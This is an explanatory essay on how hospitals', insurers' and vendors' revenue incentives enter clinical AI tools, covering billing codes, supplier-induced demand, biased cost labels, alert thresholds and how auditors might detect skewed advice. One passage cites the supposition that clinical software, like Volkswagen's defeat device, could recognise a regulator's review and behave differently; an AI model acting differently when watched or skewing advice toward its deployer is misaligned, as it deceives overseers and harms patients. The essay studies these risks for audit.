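# How deployers' revenue incentives enter professional AI tools, and how auditors could detect them

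## What does it mean for a professional tool to serve its deployer?

Doctors, financial advisers and other professionals now use software that advises them on individual cases. In medicine, this software is usually called clinical decision support. It provides alerts, defaults and recommendations about a particular patient, most of which appear inside the electronic health record. AI scribes, a newer kind of tool, listen to a visit and draft the clinical note, sometimes with suggested billing codes. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026.

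Professionals often don't choose the tools that advise them. A hospital, insurer or advisory firm buys the tool and sets it up, and that organisation often earns more from some recommendations than from others. Doctors and advisers owe a duty to their patients and clients, while the organisation also has a budget to meet. A tool designed to meet the budget would usually give the same advice as one designed to serve the patient, so the difference between them needs careful definition.

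### The parties to one clinic visit

A 70-year-old woman with diabetes and a sore knee sees her family doctor for a routine check, and an AI scribe runs on the doctor's laptop. The company that built and sold the scribe is the vendor. The clinic is the deployer, because it put the tool into use and decided which features to switch on. The doctor is the user, the woman is the patient, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, is the payer. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For instance, an insurer may pay the clinic's bill and also deploy the software that reviews it.

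As GAO describes it, the AI scribe records the conversation and summarizes it in a note, which the doctor checks. A medical coder, often using a second AI tool, then turns the note into the standard codes on the insurance claim. Much of this benefits everyone involved. The doctor saves time (two minutes per appointment in one study that GAO cites) and can look at the patient instead of the screen. A fuller note helps whoever sees the patient next, and Medicare also has an interest in accurate records.

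Whether a deployer's interests conflict with those of its patients or clients can depend on the details of a case. For example, software might suggest a higher billing level because a doctor also asked about a patient's kidneys. The clinic has earned the extra money if the doctor did the extra work. Otherwise Medicare overpays, and the patient may too, since patients often pay a share. The software might also suggest a knee scan on the clinic's own machine when a few weeks of exercise might work as well. The clinic would earn a fee and the patient would lose an afternoon. The vendor has a reason to show the clinic a return on its purchase because the clinic is the customer, not the patient. The same conflict can arise in finance when an advisory firm deploys a tool that ranks funds for its advisers, and some of those funds pay the firm more than others.

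### How the money moves

The direction a deployer would like the advice to lean depends on how the payer pays. Under fee-for-service, the payer pays for each service, so more services bring more revenue. Doctors bill a returning patient's office visit at one of five levels, and the higher levels pay more but require more complex decisions or more time. The visit note is the evidence for the level billed, so a tool that only writes notes can change revenue without mentioning a billing code.

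Hospitals work under a different rule. For most admissions Medicare pays one predetermined sum, whose size depends mainly on the patient's diagnosis group. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024), a guide from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, sets out the steps in its November 2025 revision. The main diagnosis, or the main operation, places the stay in one of 346 base groups. Most of those split into two or three, depending on whether the patient also had a complication or a major complication, which makes 772 groups in all. Each group has a weight that reflects how costly such patients usually are, and the core of the calculation is simply:

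payment = base rate × weight

The operating base rate for fiscal 2026 was $6,753 before adjustments for local wages and other factors. CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, set a 2.3 percent increase in hospital rates for fiscal 2027. The example below uses a round $6,000 to keep the arithmetic simple. Its weights are approximate fiscal 2008 values for a diabetes admission, the example in *Does Health IT Adoption Lead to Better Information or Worse Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2016).

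| Recorded alongside poorly controlled diabetes | Weight | Payment | Gain over the lowest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition that counts | 0.67 | $4,020 | |
| A complication, such as kidney stones | 0.80 | $4,800 | $780 |
| A major complication, such as end-stage kidney disease | 1.09 | $6,540 | $2,520 |

The steps exist for a good reason, since a patient whose kidneys have failed costs more to look after. But the hospital bears that cost whether or not it records the code. Recording the code adds only documentation work, so most of the extra $2,520 is margin. Gowrisankaran and colleagues point out that this work takes real effort, because staff have to specify the condition and put the supporting evidence in the chart.

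The amount a condition adds to the bill also depends on what the patient is being treated for. In their example, coronary bypass surgery had only two weights, 6.45 with a major complication and 4.92 without. Under those weights, kidney stones add nothing to the bypass bill, though they add $780 to the diabetes bill.

Private insurers work under a third arrangement. In 2025, 55 percent of eligible Medicare beneficiaries were covered by private plans through Medicare Advantage. Medicare pays the insurer a fixed sum per member, and the insurer pays for the member's care. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) puts the average payment at $16,242 for 2026. To stop insurers from losing money on sick members, Medicare adjusts the payment by a risk score. MedPAC's January slides (2026) describe the score as an index of predicted spending, based on demographics and diagnoses, in which 1.0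 is the national average. On a base payment of $13,000, a diagnosis that raised a member's score from 1.0 to 1.1 would bring the insurer another $1,300 a year, whether or not anyone treated the condition.

An insurer of this kind gains from more diagnoses and fewer services, while a fee-for-service clinic gains from more services. A tool that favors its deployer could therefore encourage more services or fewer, depending on how the deployer makes money.

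### Codes that look alike on a bill

Writers on this subject use several terms loosely. Upcoding means billing a more severe or complex code than the facts support. Complete coding, which hospitals also call charge capture, means recording true conditions or work that earlier went unbilled. Both raise the bill. Coding intensity is the broader term for how severe or complex patients and visits appear in the codes, correct or not. MedPAC includes in it both fraudulent diagnoses and the fuller documentation that private plans collect. *Medicare Advantage*, a page in AARP's policy book, puts "upcoding" in brackets after "coding intensity", as if they meant the same thing. MedPAC projects that coding intensity will put Medicare Advantage members' risk scores about 10 percent above those of similar people in traditional Medicare in 2026. It also says that the available data are often insufficient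 to separate the causes. The cause matters a great deal when judging a tool, even though it makes no difference to Medicare's budget, since the payment is too high either way.

Three hypothetical hospitals each send Medicare the $4,800 diabetes bill, with kidney stones as the complication. At Northside, the patient has no stones, so the code is false. At Riverside, the stones are real, but the software looks for them only where they would move the patient into a better-paid group, so it prompts for stones in diabetes admissions but never in bypass admissions. At Lakeview, the stones are also real, but the software lists every condition in every chart, whether or not it raises the payment, and flags codes that staff should remove.

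A payer who sees one claim from each hospital sees three identical claims. Reading the patient's chart would expose Northside, where the chart doesn't support the code, but it wouldn't distinguish Riverside from Lakeview, where it does. To tell those two apart, someone has to compare across patients and check whether the software searches as thoroughly when no revenue is at stake and whether it ever removes a code.

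A hospital can overbill by adding only correct codes. This weakens the defense Riverside's managers could reasonably offer, that every code they billed was true and that they used Medicare's own price list to decide where to look. Suppose that among 100 diabetes admissions, clerks missed real kidney stones in ten and wrongly recorded stones in another ten. The errors cancel, so the hospital's total is right. The hospital then runs a one-way review, which searches for codes to add but not for codes to remove. It finds the ten missed cases, correctly adds their codes, and bills $780 more for each. The hospital has now billed $7,800 more than the facts support, because the ten wrong codes are still there.

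### When the advice follows the margin

The Riverside case suggests a general definition, that a tool serves its deployer where its advice would change if the deployer's margin changed but the patient's facts did not. Let *x* be the patient's facts, *m* the deployer's margin on each option, and *A*(*x*, *m*) the advice. The tool serves the deployer wherever *A*(*x*, *m*) differs from *A*(*x*, *m′*), where *m′* is a different set of margins.

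If the prompt in the sore knee example would have appeared even if the clinic had earned nothing from scans, the advice rested on other grounds and the clinic's profit was a by-product. Otherwise, the profit was part of the reason the prompt appeared.

The comparison in this definition must change only the deployer's earnings, so the patient's facts, which are held fixed, have to include what she pays herself. If Medicare doubled the price of a scan, her share might rise too, and a tool designed only to serve her interests could properly recommend fewer scans. The comparison also has to include whether the people who wrote, bought or switched on a rule would have done the same under a different margin, because a rule written last year will not change automatically when a price does.

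Profit alone doesn't show that a tool serves its deployer under this definition, and it shouldn't, because a reminder that a diabetic patient is due for an eye examination can both earn the clinic a fee and save the patient's sight. A harder case is a clinic that switches on only the reminders that earn it money. The doctor then misses other useful reminders, but a reviewer who checked each alert for harm would find none, because every reminder that appears is good for the patient.

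*Stakeholder bias in best practice advisories* (Baird, Kibbe and Lesandrini, 2020) proposes a related test for pop-up alerts, which is whether each design choice benefits patients at least as much as it benefits anyone else. The test suits a design committee but is harder for an auditor to apply, because the auditor would need a common scale for hospital revenue and patients' health. The clinic whose only reminders are those that bring in revenue might well pass. The test does cover some cases that the margin definition misses. One of the paper's examples is an alert that steers work to physicians to protect the profession's authority, which need not earn the deployer anything.

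They also describe a hard-to-classify alert that notifies a hospital doctor when a new patient was admitted for the same problem within the past 30 days. That may be useful history. It may also be a hint to find a different diagnosis, because Medicare penalises hospitals for excess readmissions. With the margin definition, an auditor at least knows where to look. According to MedPAC, the penalty covers six conditions, including heart failure and pneumonia, and can take up to 3 percent of a hospital's operating base payments. An alert that fired only for those six would be suspicious, but it would not prove a financial motive, since a hospital might have picked the same conditions on medical grounds.

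Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the case of a short 14-year-old boy for whom growth hormone was a debatable treatment, and told the model to take the part of the doctor, the insurer or the parents. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes such an experiment, in which the model recommended treatment in the role of a specialist and produced a scientific rationale for refusal in the role of an insurer's representative. Either answer was defensible, because the boy's hormone peak was 8 nanograms per millilitre, below the usual US threshold of 10 but above the threshold of 7 that many other countries use. Yu and colleagues use an old distinction from decision analysis between the probability of an outcome and the value that someone places on it. Two advisers can agree on every probability and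 still disagree about the injections, so a deployer's interest can influence advice through the values without any false statement of fact. The experiment varied the model's role rather than a profit margin, so it is evidence that advice can change when the facts don't, but not that any insurer has set up a tool this way.

Advice shaped by the deployer's profit margin is not always bad. Payers sometimes pay more for a service because they want clinics to provide more of it, and a clinic that responds is doing what the payer hoped. The definition covers only the cause of the advice, so auditors need separate evidence to determine whether it harmed the patient.

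### Early warnings

*How AI can distort clinical decision-making to prioritize profits over patients* (Palmer, 2025) describes a call, more than a decade earlier, between a drug company and the head of a social network for people with diabetes. The company wanted the network to encourage its members to take a laboratory test that could show who needed a helpful drug, and could also sell the drug. Ken Mandl, who directs the computational health informatics programme at Boston Children's Hospital, had joined the call. Before the current AI tools existed, he coined the word "biomarkup" for the way commercial interests shape the creation, adoption and reading of apparently objective medical measures. In a 2025 article in *NEJM AI*, he extended the worry to AI and to revenue software that raises reimbursement by "nudging clinicians toward more lucrative care pathways". *Artificial intelligence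 as a new commercial determinant of health* (Bavli, Lexchin and colleagues, 2026), published in the *BMJ* in July 2026, is a further warning.

Char, Shah and Magnus (2018) wrote in *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care* that decision support could raise its designers' or purchasers' profits by recommending drugs, tests or devices in which they held a stake, or by changing where patients were referred, and that the clinicians using it might not know. They thought the risk arose because the people who build and buy such systems are seldom the ones treating patients. This was conjecture in 2018, but less than two years later the records vendor Practice Fusion settled a US case over an opioid alert that a drug company had paid it to create.

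Char and colleagues drew their precedents from outside medicine. Uber had used a program called Greyball to predict which customers were undercover officials, so it could get around local rules. Volkswagen had sold cars whose software cut nitrogen oxide emissions during tests. Char and colleagues saw no reason why clinical software could not similarly recognise when a hospital regulator was reviewing it.

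## What does the theory of supplier-induced demand predict?

Health economists have studied for decades whether doctors' income influences their advice. They call this effect supplier-induced demand. The simplest model of it assumes that the doctor who gives the advice also collects the fee, so it needs some changes before it applies to a hospital that configures software for salaried doctors.

### Why patients can't check the advice they buy

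*A Systematised Review of Policy Responses to Supplier-Induced Demand* (Mnguni, 2024) quotes a sentence that the American health researcher Milton Roemer wrote in 1961: "In an insured population, a hospital bed built is a bed filled." In most markets a new supplier has to win customers from existing ones. Roemer's remark implied that a hospital can fill new beds without taking patients from other hospitals, because insured patients have little reason to refuse a bed and doctors decide who needs one.

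*Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2013) reviews the history of induced demand and credits the economist Robert Evans with the concept, in 1974. Patients rely on doctors to tell them what the options are and what each is likely to do, so a doctor can shift what patients ask for. In 1978 Victor Fuchs reported that places with more surgeons had more surgery. Thomas McGuire later supplied the standard definition, under which a doctor induces demand by influencing it "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient". Under this definition, a doctor who recommends knee scans because he sincerely overrates them is not inducing demand. The definition also fits software badly, because software has no opinion of its own to go against. A wider definition covers both cases by counting advice as inducement if it leads a patient to accept more or different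 care than the patient would choose if fully informed.

Economists call medical advice a credence good because the buyer can't tell whether it was needed, even after buying it. If the woman with the sore knee has the scan and her knee improves, she won't know whether a few weeks of exercise would have worked as well. Darby and Karni described such goods in 1973, using car mechanics and doctors as examples. Dai and Singh, in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, summarise two checks that later theorists thought might keep sellers honest. A doctor who recommends too much may lose reputation, and patients can get a second opinion. Both checks are weak in an emergency, and insurance weakens them further because the patient pays only part of the price.

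### The model in symbols

Let *I* be the number of services a doctor induces in a week and *m* the margin on each. Inducing also has a personal cost. The doctor has to persuade the patient, may feel bad about it, and risks a complaint. Suppose that this cost is *kI*²/2, where *k* measures how quickly it rises. The doctor then chooses *I* to maximise

*mI* − *kI*²/2

An additional induced service brings in *m* and costs the doctor *kI*, so the doctor stops where the two are equal:

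*I* = *m*/*k*

With a margin *m* of $50 and *k* = 10, the doctor induces five services a week, earning $250 at a personal cost equivalent to $125. If *k* halves to 5, the doctor induces ten services a week, and the net gain, *m*²/(2*k*), doubles from $125 to $250. Anything that cuts *k* from 10 to 5 is therefore worth $125 a week to this doctor.

The margin can also be negative, as for an insurer paid a fixed sum per member. With *m* = −50, the same formula gives *I* = −5, or five useful services withheld. Models of this kind predict too much care under fee-for-service and too little under fixed payments.

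McGuire and Pauly extended the model in 1991 by letting the value of an extra dollar, λ, depend on how many dollars the doctor already has. Inducement is then *I* = λ*m*/*k*. Suppose λ starts at 1 and a payer cuts its fee, so the margin *m* falls from $50 to $40. If λ stays at 1, inducement falls from five services to four, as it would for any seller whose product became less profitable. But the cut also makes the doctor poorer, which can raise λ. If λ rises to 1.5, inducement rises to six. In this example, the income effect outweighs the lower margin whenever λ rises above 1.25.

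US officials budgeted for the income effect. In a 1998 letter cited by the blog Healthcare Economist, the agency then running Medicare put the typical offset at 50 percent. At that rate, a 20 percent fee cut would bring 12.5 percent more services, so spending would fall by only 10 percent.

The theory therefore allows volume to rise or fall after a fee cut, depending on how much of the doctor's income is at stake. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births* uses this to explain why studies of Medicare and Medicaid disagreed. Some doctors specialise in Medicare patients, so a Medicare fee cut hurts them badly. Patients on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, usually make up a smaller part of a practice. *Physician Fees and Procedure Intensity* (Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin, 1998) found that Medicaid patients had more caesareans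 where the programme paid a larger premium for the operation, which is the ordinary response to a higher price.

*Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery* repeated that analysis on the same data and found that coincident trends explained much of the relation. It estimated an effect of about one percentage point for an extra $1,000 in current dollars, compared with the original estimate of 0.7 points for an extra $100.

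### The trouble with counting surgeons

Fuchs's finding could also arise because surgeons settle where people are sicker or want more operations. Auster and Oaxaca argued in 1981 that studies which include the number of doctors in a demand equation can't separate this explanation from inducement, because supply and demand influence each other. In 1994 Dranove and Wehner applied the usual method to childbirth, and it appeared to show that more obstetricians cause more births. That result is implausible, so the method could not be trusted on surgery either.

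Much of the literature is still open to this objection. Mnguni reviewed 11 studies and reports that ten found induced demand, but many of those findings rest on high or rising volumes of care that patients' needs could not explain. Four other studies have stronger designs. In three, something outside the doctor's control changed the doctor's financial incentive, and the fourth compares patients with different levels of knowledge.

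Gruber and Owings (1996), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, used the fall in American births between 1970 and 1982. Fewer births meant less income for obstetricians, who could make up some of the loss by performing more caesareans, which pay more than vaginal deliveries. In the model, λ rises while *m* stays constant, so this tests the income effect alone. A 10 percent drop in fertility was associated with a 0.6 percentage point rise in the chance of a caesarean. Obstetricians did not cause the fall in births, so the design avoids the problem of surgeons moving to where the work is. It does less to rule out the possibility that mothers were asking for more caesareans. Births also fell by about 10 percent between 1989 and 1996, but caesarean rates fell too. This may be because managed care was spreading in those years and often removed the financial reason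 to operate.

Dafny studied hospitals instead of doctors. Until 1988, many of Medicare's diagnosis groups came in pairs, and a patient went into the better-paid group if he or she had complications or was at least 70. Medicare then dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. On average, prices rose 11 percent for the better-paid group in each pair and fell 6 percent for the other, according to NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011). *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) found that hospitals moved patients into the codes whose price had risen most and collected an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. For-profit hospitals did this most. Because the price changes came from an administrative correction, a change in what patients needed can't easily explain the hospitals' response.

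Hospitals did not admit more patients with the better-paid diagnoses, and except in elective diagnoses there was little sign of more intensive treatment. The model can explain why coding changed more than treatment, because *k* is much lower for codes than for care. Changing a code requires no patient's consent and puts nobody through an operation. Dafny calls the response upcoding, but some of it may have been more complete coding, because hospitals also had a new reason to record real complications in patients over 70.

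Payment for doctors' own services does affect the care patients receive. In 1997 Medicare merged its 210 regional payment areas into 89, which raised fees in some counties and lowered them in others for reasons unrelated to local health. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) found that a 2 percent rise in payment led to 3 percent more care, so spending rose by about 5 percent. Elective procedures such as cataract surgery responded strongly, while dialysis and cancer procedures hardly responded at all. This pattern fits the model if *k* is low where the right choice is debatable and high where unneeded treatment would clearly hurt someone.

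Their result also contradicts the official assumption that a fee cut produces a large offsetting rise in volume. Clemens and Gottlieb think investment is part of the reason, because higher fees lead doctors to buy equipment such as MRI scanners, which they then use. But some of the extra care may not have been induced, since it could have gone to patients who would have wanted it anyway. The effects on health were small, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

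### When the patient is also a doctor

The designs above measure how advice changes when financial incentives change. They can't show how much inducement exists when prices are stable, because that requires knowing what patients would have chosen with full information. Johnson and Rehavi studied doctors giving birth, who come close to having that information. They linked California birth records for 1996 to 2005 with the state's register of licensed doctors. Of the 583,126 first births to parents with at least one college degree between them, 3,296 were to mothers who were doctors.

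Mothers who were doctors were 7 percent less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers. The whole difference came from operations that followed an attempt at labour, where doctors' rates were 11 percent lower. This counts against the objection about patient demand, because if the other mothers had simply preferred surgery, more of them would have scheduled it. Within the same hospital, the gap in unscheduled operations was still 9 percent, so doctors choosing better hospitals cannot explain all of it. In Texas, where the records named the obstetrician, most of the gap in the overall caesarean rate remained among patients of the same obstetrician.

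They then compared hospitals that pay doctors differently. About 15 percent of California births took place in hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation, an insurer that runs its own hospitals and pays its doctors a salary. Nobody there earned more from surgery. Mothers who were not doctors had caesareans in 26.1 percent of births at these hospitals and 29.2 percent elsewhere. Among mothers who were doctors, the risk-adjusted rate was the same in both settings. Financial incentives therefore affected the treatment of mothers who had to rely on their doctors' advice, but not of informed mothers.

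Other explanations remain possible. Doctors giving birth might avoid surgery because they lose a lot of income when they take time off work, but lawyers, who also lose a lot, had more caesareans than other educated women. Obstetricians might be acting out of fear of lawsuits or for convenience as well as for fees, and the insurer's hospitals may differ from others in more than pay. Still, this is the best of the four studies on whether inducement harms anyone, a question that Labelle and colleagues criticized the field in 1993 for neglecting. The doctors and their babies had fewer complications, and their hospital charges were similar apart from the savings on surgery.

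The same kind of comparison works outside medicine. Johnson and Rehavi cite a 2008 study by Levitt and Syverson, in which American estate agents with their own houses on the market waited slightly longer to sell and got higher prices than they did for clients.

Money is only one influence on advice. *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2025) lists it alongside training, experience, colleagues' habits and lack of time. The review *Looking inside the lab* reports that people playing doctors in laboratory experiments respond to payment in the predicted direction, but less so when they are altruistic or when the patient is seriously ill. The value of *k* evidently varies between doctors, so a forecast based on the margin alone will be wrong about many of them.

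### Putting software into the model

A tool can change *k*. Part of a doctor's personal cost is the work of persuading a patient and the discomfort of knowing why. A doctor who takes a prompt for a neutral reading of the evidence can pass it on in good faith, without most of that discomfort. The tool may also reduce the doctor's legal risk. In Dai and Singh's model, a doctor chooses between a standard treatment and a non-standard one that may pay more but carries legal risk. Under the liability rules they treat as current practice, that risk is smaller if an AI system recommended the non-standard treatment. The AI signal in their model can be wrong but is not deliberately skewed. If a deployer could skew it toward the better-paid treatment, the doctor would get both the extra revenue and some legal protection.

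Software can also move the decision to the doctor's employer. A salaried doctor has *m* = 0 and, in the basic model, induces nothing, but the hospital still earns its $50. If the hospital sets the prompts, for example by choosing how high a patient's risk must be before one appears, the margin and *k* that matter are the hospital's. That *k* is probably low, because the manager who picks the setting never meets the patient. Salaries have long been a standard remedy for inducement, and the theory implies that they protect patients less once the employer writes part of the advice. They still offer some protection, because the doctor can refuse a prompt.

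Scale increases the gain from inducing demand. Suppose a setting in the tool adds one $50 service per hundred visits, or 50 cents a visit. A doctor with 3,000 visits a year would gain $1,500 and might not bother, but a hospital chain with two million visits would gain $1 million. Scale also makes second opinions less useful, because the second doctor may use the same tool. But a setting leaves a record, and a bias too small to notice in one doctor's bills may be visible across two million visits. A deployer that fears investigators could therefore face a higher *k* than any single doctor.

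These predictions assume the tool is biased toward the deployer. A tool that tells the doctor and the patient what the evidence supports would have the opposite effect. The mothers who were doctors escaped the effect of the fee because they knew enough to question the advice, and a patient with good information might get some of the same protection.

### An experiment with AI advice and three ways of paying

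Wang, Wei and Xue (2024) tested the helpful case in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*. They gave each of 120 Chinese medical students 20 cases from the national licensing examination. The students knew that only one of five drugs was right for each case, but they could prescribe two. The researchers counted any second drug as overuse. Each answer also determined a donation to a charity for sick children, which represented the patient's welfare. The donation was 8 yuan for the right drug alone, 6 for the right drug and a wrong one, 2 for a single wrong drug and nothing for two wrong drugs.

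Each student worked under one of three pay schemes. They answered each case alone, then answered again after seeing a recommendation and explanation from GPT-4. GPT-4 answered about 74 percent of such questions correctly.

| Student's pay per case | Prescribed two drugs, before and after AI advice | Included the right drug, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: 3 yuan for any answer | 24.3% → 16.0% | 56.3% → 77.3% |
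| By volume: 2 yuan for one drug, 4 for two | 58.1% → 42.9% | 67.3% → 82.5% |
| Aligned with the patient: from 6 yuan for the right drug alone down to 0 for two wrong ones | 26.0% → 9.8% | 66.1% → 77.5% |

Overuse fell under every payment scheme and accuracy rose. But students paid by volume still prescribed a second drug in 42.9 percent of cases after seeing the AI's advice, far more often than students on flat pay who had seen none. Wang and colleagues attribute 57 percent of the overuse under volume pay to money. Students prescribed a second drug in about a quarter of cases even when it earned them nothing or lost them money, and the remaining 33 of the 58 percentage points appeared only when it earned them money. The advice seems to have mainly reduced the overuse that came from not knowing the answer.

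Every student answered first without the AI and then with it, so a second look might have changed some answers by itself. *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024) describes the plan for a follow-up with practising doctors, which avoids this problem by giving the advice to some participants and withholding it from others. The published results cover 196 doctors in Wuhan. Unnecessary prescribing fell by 10.9 to 25.7 percentage points, depending on the pay scheme. It fell most under flat pay, and volume pay again weakened the effect.

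Neither experiment tested a tool with a revenue goal. The AI always recommended a single drug, so following it meant prescribing less. But the students changed their answer in the direction of the advice in about 48 percent of cases, and nothing in the design suggests that they would have resisted a recommendation to add a second drug. A related experiment, *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), gave 257 medical students AI advice with or without an explanation. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, because they were equally persuasive in both cases.

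## How does a revenue goal get into a tool?

The AI in those prescribing experiments had no revenue goal, but a deployed tool can acquire one at any stage, from the choice of what it predicts to the adjustments its vendor makes after launch. At some stages this happens only if someone wants the revenue, but at others using a convenient data set is enough to introduce the goal.

### The quantity the tool predicts

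A prediction tool learns to estimate one measured quantity, called the label. Hospitals often want to know something that nobody records directly, such as how much help a patient needs, so developers pick a substitute. Spending is a common substitute because every insurance claim has a dollar figure.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial tool that used this substitute. The tool was trained to predict each patient's medical spending in the next year, and race was not an input. It used this score to select patients for a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and family doctors considered those above the 55th.

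The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital with their later costs and health. The tool predicted costs well, since Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs. But it was a poor guide to need, since at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because they had poorer access to care and a worse relationship with the health system. Closing the gap in health between patients with equal scores would have raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

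Doctors made the final enrolment decisions and corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
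|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of these labels. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the hospital's contracts put it at financial risk for the patients' care, so the cost label was close to what its budget depended on. The study shows that a financial measure can redirect care without anyone intending it, though it doesn't show that the tool raised anyone's profit.

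The tool's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores. Replacing the label with an index of health and cost cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. New York regulators told UnitedHealth, whose Optum division sold the tool, to prove it was unbiased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. In a statement in the magazine Government Technology, the company said the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The statement was accurate, but designing the model to predict cost was the problem. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* reports that Obermeyer has since found similar results with other partners. *Detecting, Characterizing,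 and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that could identify the least biased label from the records of 1,024 patients.

### The records it learns from

Billing records can also distort a tool's inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used synthetic data released by Obermeyer and colleagues to train two models to predict costs. One used 128 measures of current health, and the other added past spending, age, sex and race. At every programme size, the larger model found fewer of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. If two patients are equally ill but one sees specialists more often, past spending correctly predicts that this patient will cost more next year. A model that uses past spending can therefore give that patient higher priority for help, even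 though both need it equally.

Coding software that learns from old bills has a related problem, because those bills reflect the prices of their time. The hypothetical Riverside hospital looked for kidney stones only in patients for whom the code paid. A model trained on its claims would learn that stones are common in diabetes patients and rare in bypass patients, and would suggest codes accordingly without ever seeing a price list. Like an old rule, it would not respond to a new price until someone retrained it, so an auditor who varied only the price would miss the bias.

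### The threshold for an alert

Many tools calculate the probability that a patient has a condition and show an alert when it is high enough. Suppose that treatment is worth *B* = 100 points to a patient who has the condition and costs *H* = 25 points to one who doesn't. For a patient with probability *p*, the expected gain from treatment is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

This is positive, and the tool should recommend treatment, when

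*p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*) = 25/125 = 0.20

Now suppose the deployer earns $200 on each treatment, whether or not the patient has the condition, and counts every $20 as one point. This adds a weighted margin *M* of 10 points to the expected gain, and the threshold becomes

*p* > (*H* − *M*)/(*B* + *H*) = (25 − 10)/125 = 0.12

All the extra recommendations go to patients whose probability of having the condition is between 12 and 20 percent, since those above 20 percent would have received one anyway. A patient at 16 percent loses 5 points on average, while the deployer gains 10. Among 1,000 such patients, 160 have the condition and benefit from treatment, and the other 840 are worse off. The deployer can easily defend the lower threshold by pointing to the 160 real cases that a 20 percent threshold would have missed.

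For an insurer that loses money on each treatment, *M* is negative. When *M* is −10 points, the threshold rises from 20 to 28 percent, and patients whose probability falls between the two miss a treatment worth having.

A designer who put the harm at about 14 points instead of 25 would reach a threshold of 0.12 with no margin, so the threshold alone doesn't prove that anyone included revenue. The model's probabilities can be exactly right in both cases, so checking its accuracy wouldn't distinguish them. The auditor needs to know how someone arrived at the threshold.

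Doctors would probably not notice a threshold of 0.12 where 0.20 was right, since they have failed to notice large errors before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had deployed. Across 38,455 hospital stays, about 88 percent of the model's alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Hospitals had used it routinely without recognising this, because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time. The review treats the errors as poor performance and does not suggest a financial motive.

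### Rules, and reviews that run one way

Many alerts follow a rule that someone wrote, such as a reminder about overdue eye examinations for diabetic patients, and involve no prediction. Revenue can influence both which rules people write and which ones the hospital switches on.

Documentation software is the clearest example. It compares the patient's chart with the codes on the draft bill. If its designer has it look only for missing codes, and not for codes the chart doesn't support, the record can be one-sided even when every code it adds is correct.

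Vendors often emphasise adding diagnoses when they describe their tools. The scribe vendor Abridge (2026) describes a feature that detects "missing or under-specified diagnoses" during a hospital stay and puts a question to the doctor inside the note. Iodine Software advertised "financially targeted retrospective reviews" in 2025. Neither description rules out removing diagnoses. Another vendor, SmarterDx, says its software corrects codes "in both directions", including changes that move a patient to a lower-paid group, so vendors can evidently sell two-way reviews.

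Software that searches a hospital's charts for missed codes could also look for unsupported ones with little added work. A hospital could argue that it needs software only for missed codes because payers already employ auditors to find unsupported ones. Insurers, after all, search their own members' charts for missing diagnoses. But a payer has to open a chart to find an unsupported code, while the hospital's software already has every chart open.

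Software that looks for billing errors in both directions can still lead staff to correct mostly the ones that raise revenue. Suppose it finds 200 mismatches a day, staff have time to check 50, and the list puts the largest revenue gains first. Staff never reach the downgrades at the bottom. Iodine Software (2025) says that its product reviews every discharge and prioritises what it finds, which is sensible when staff are short of time, but the effect on the bill depends on how the findings are ranked.

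### Defaults, wording and ranking

A tool can recommend the same options to everyone and still favour one of them. For the woman with the sore knee, the order form might open with the scan already ticked, or the prompt might read "Consider imaging" instead of "Most knees like this improve with exercise". Both prompts could be accurate, and the doctor could ignore either.

Abridge says its documentation prompts appear "before signature, not after discharge", while the doctor is still writing the note. The doctor remembers the visit better then, so the answer is more likely to be accurate. But a prompt accepted during writing may leave only the finished note, unless the software keeps a log, whereas a written question sent weeks later leaves a document that a reviewer can find.

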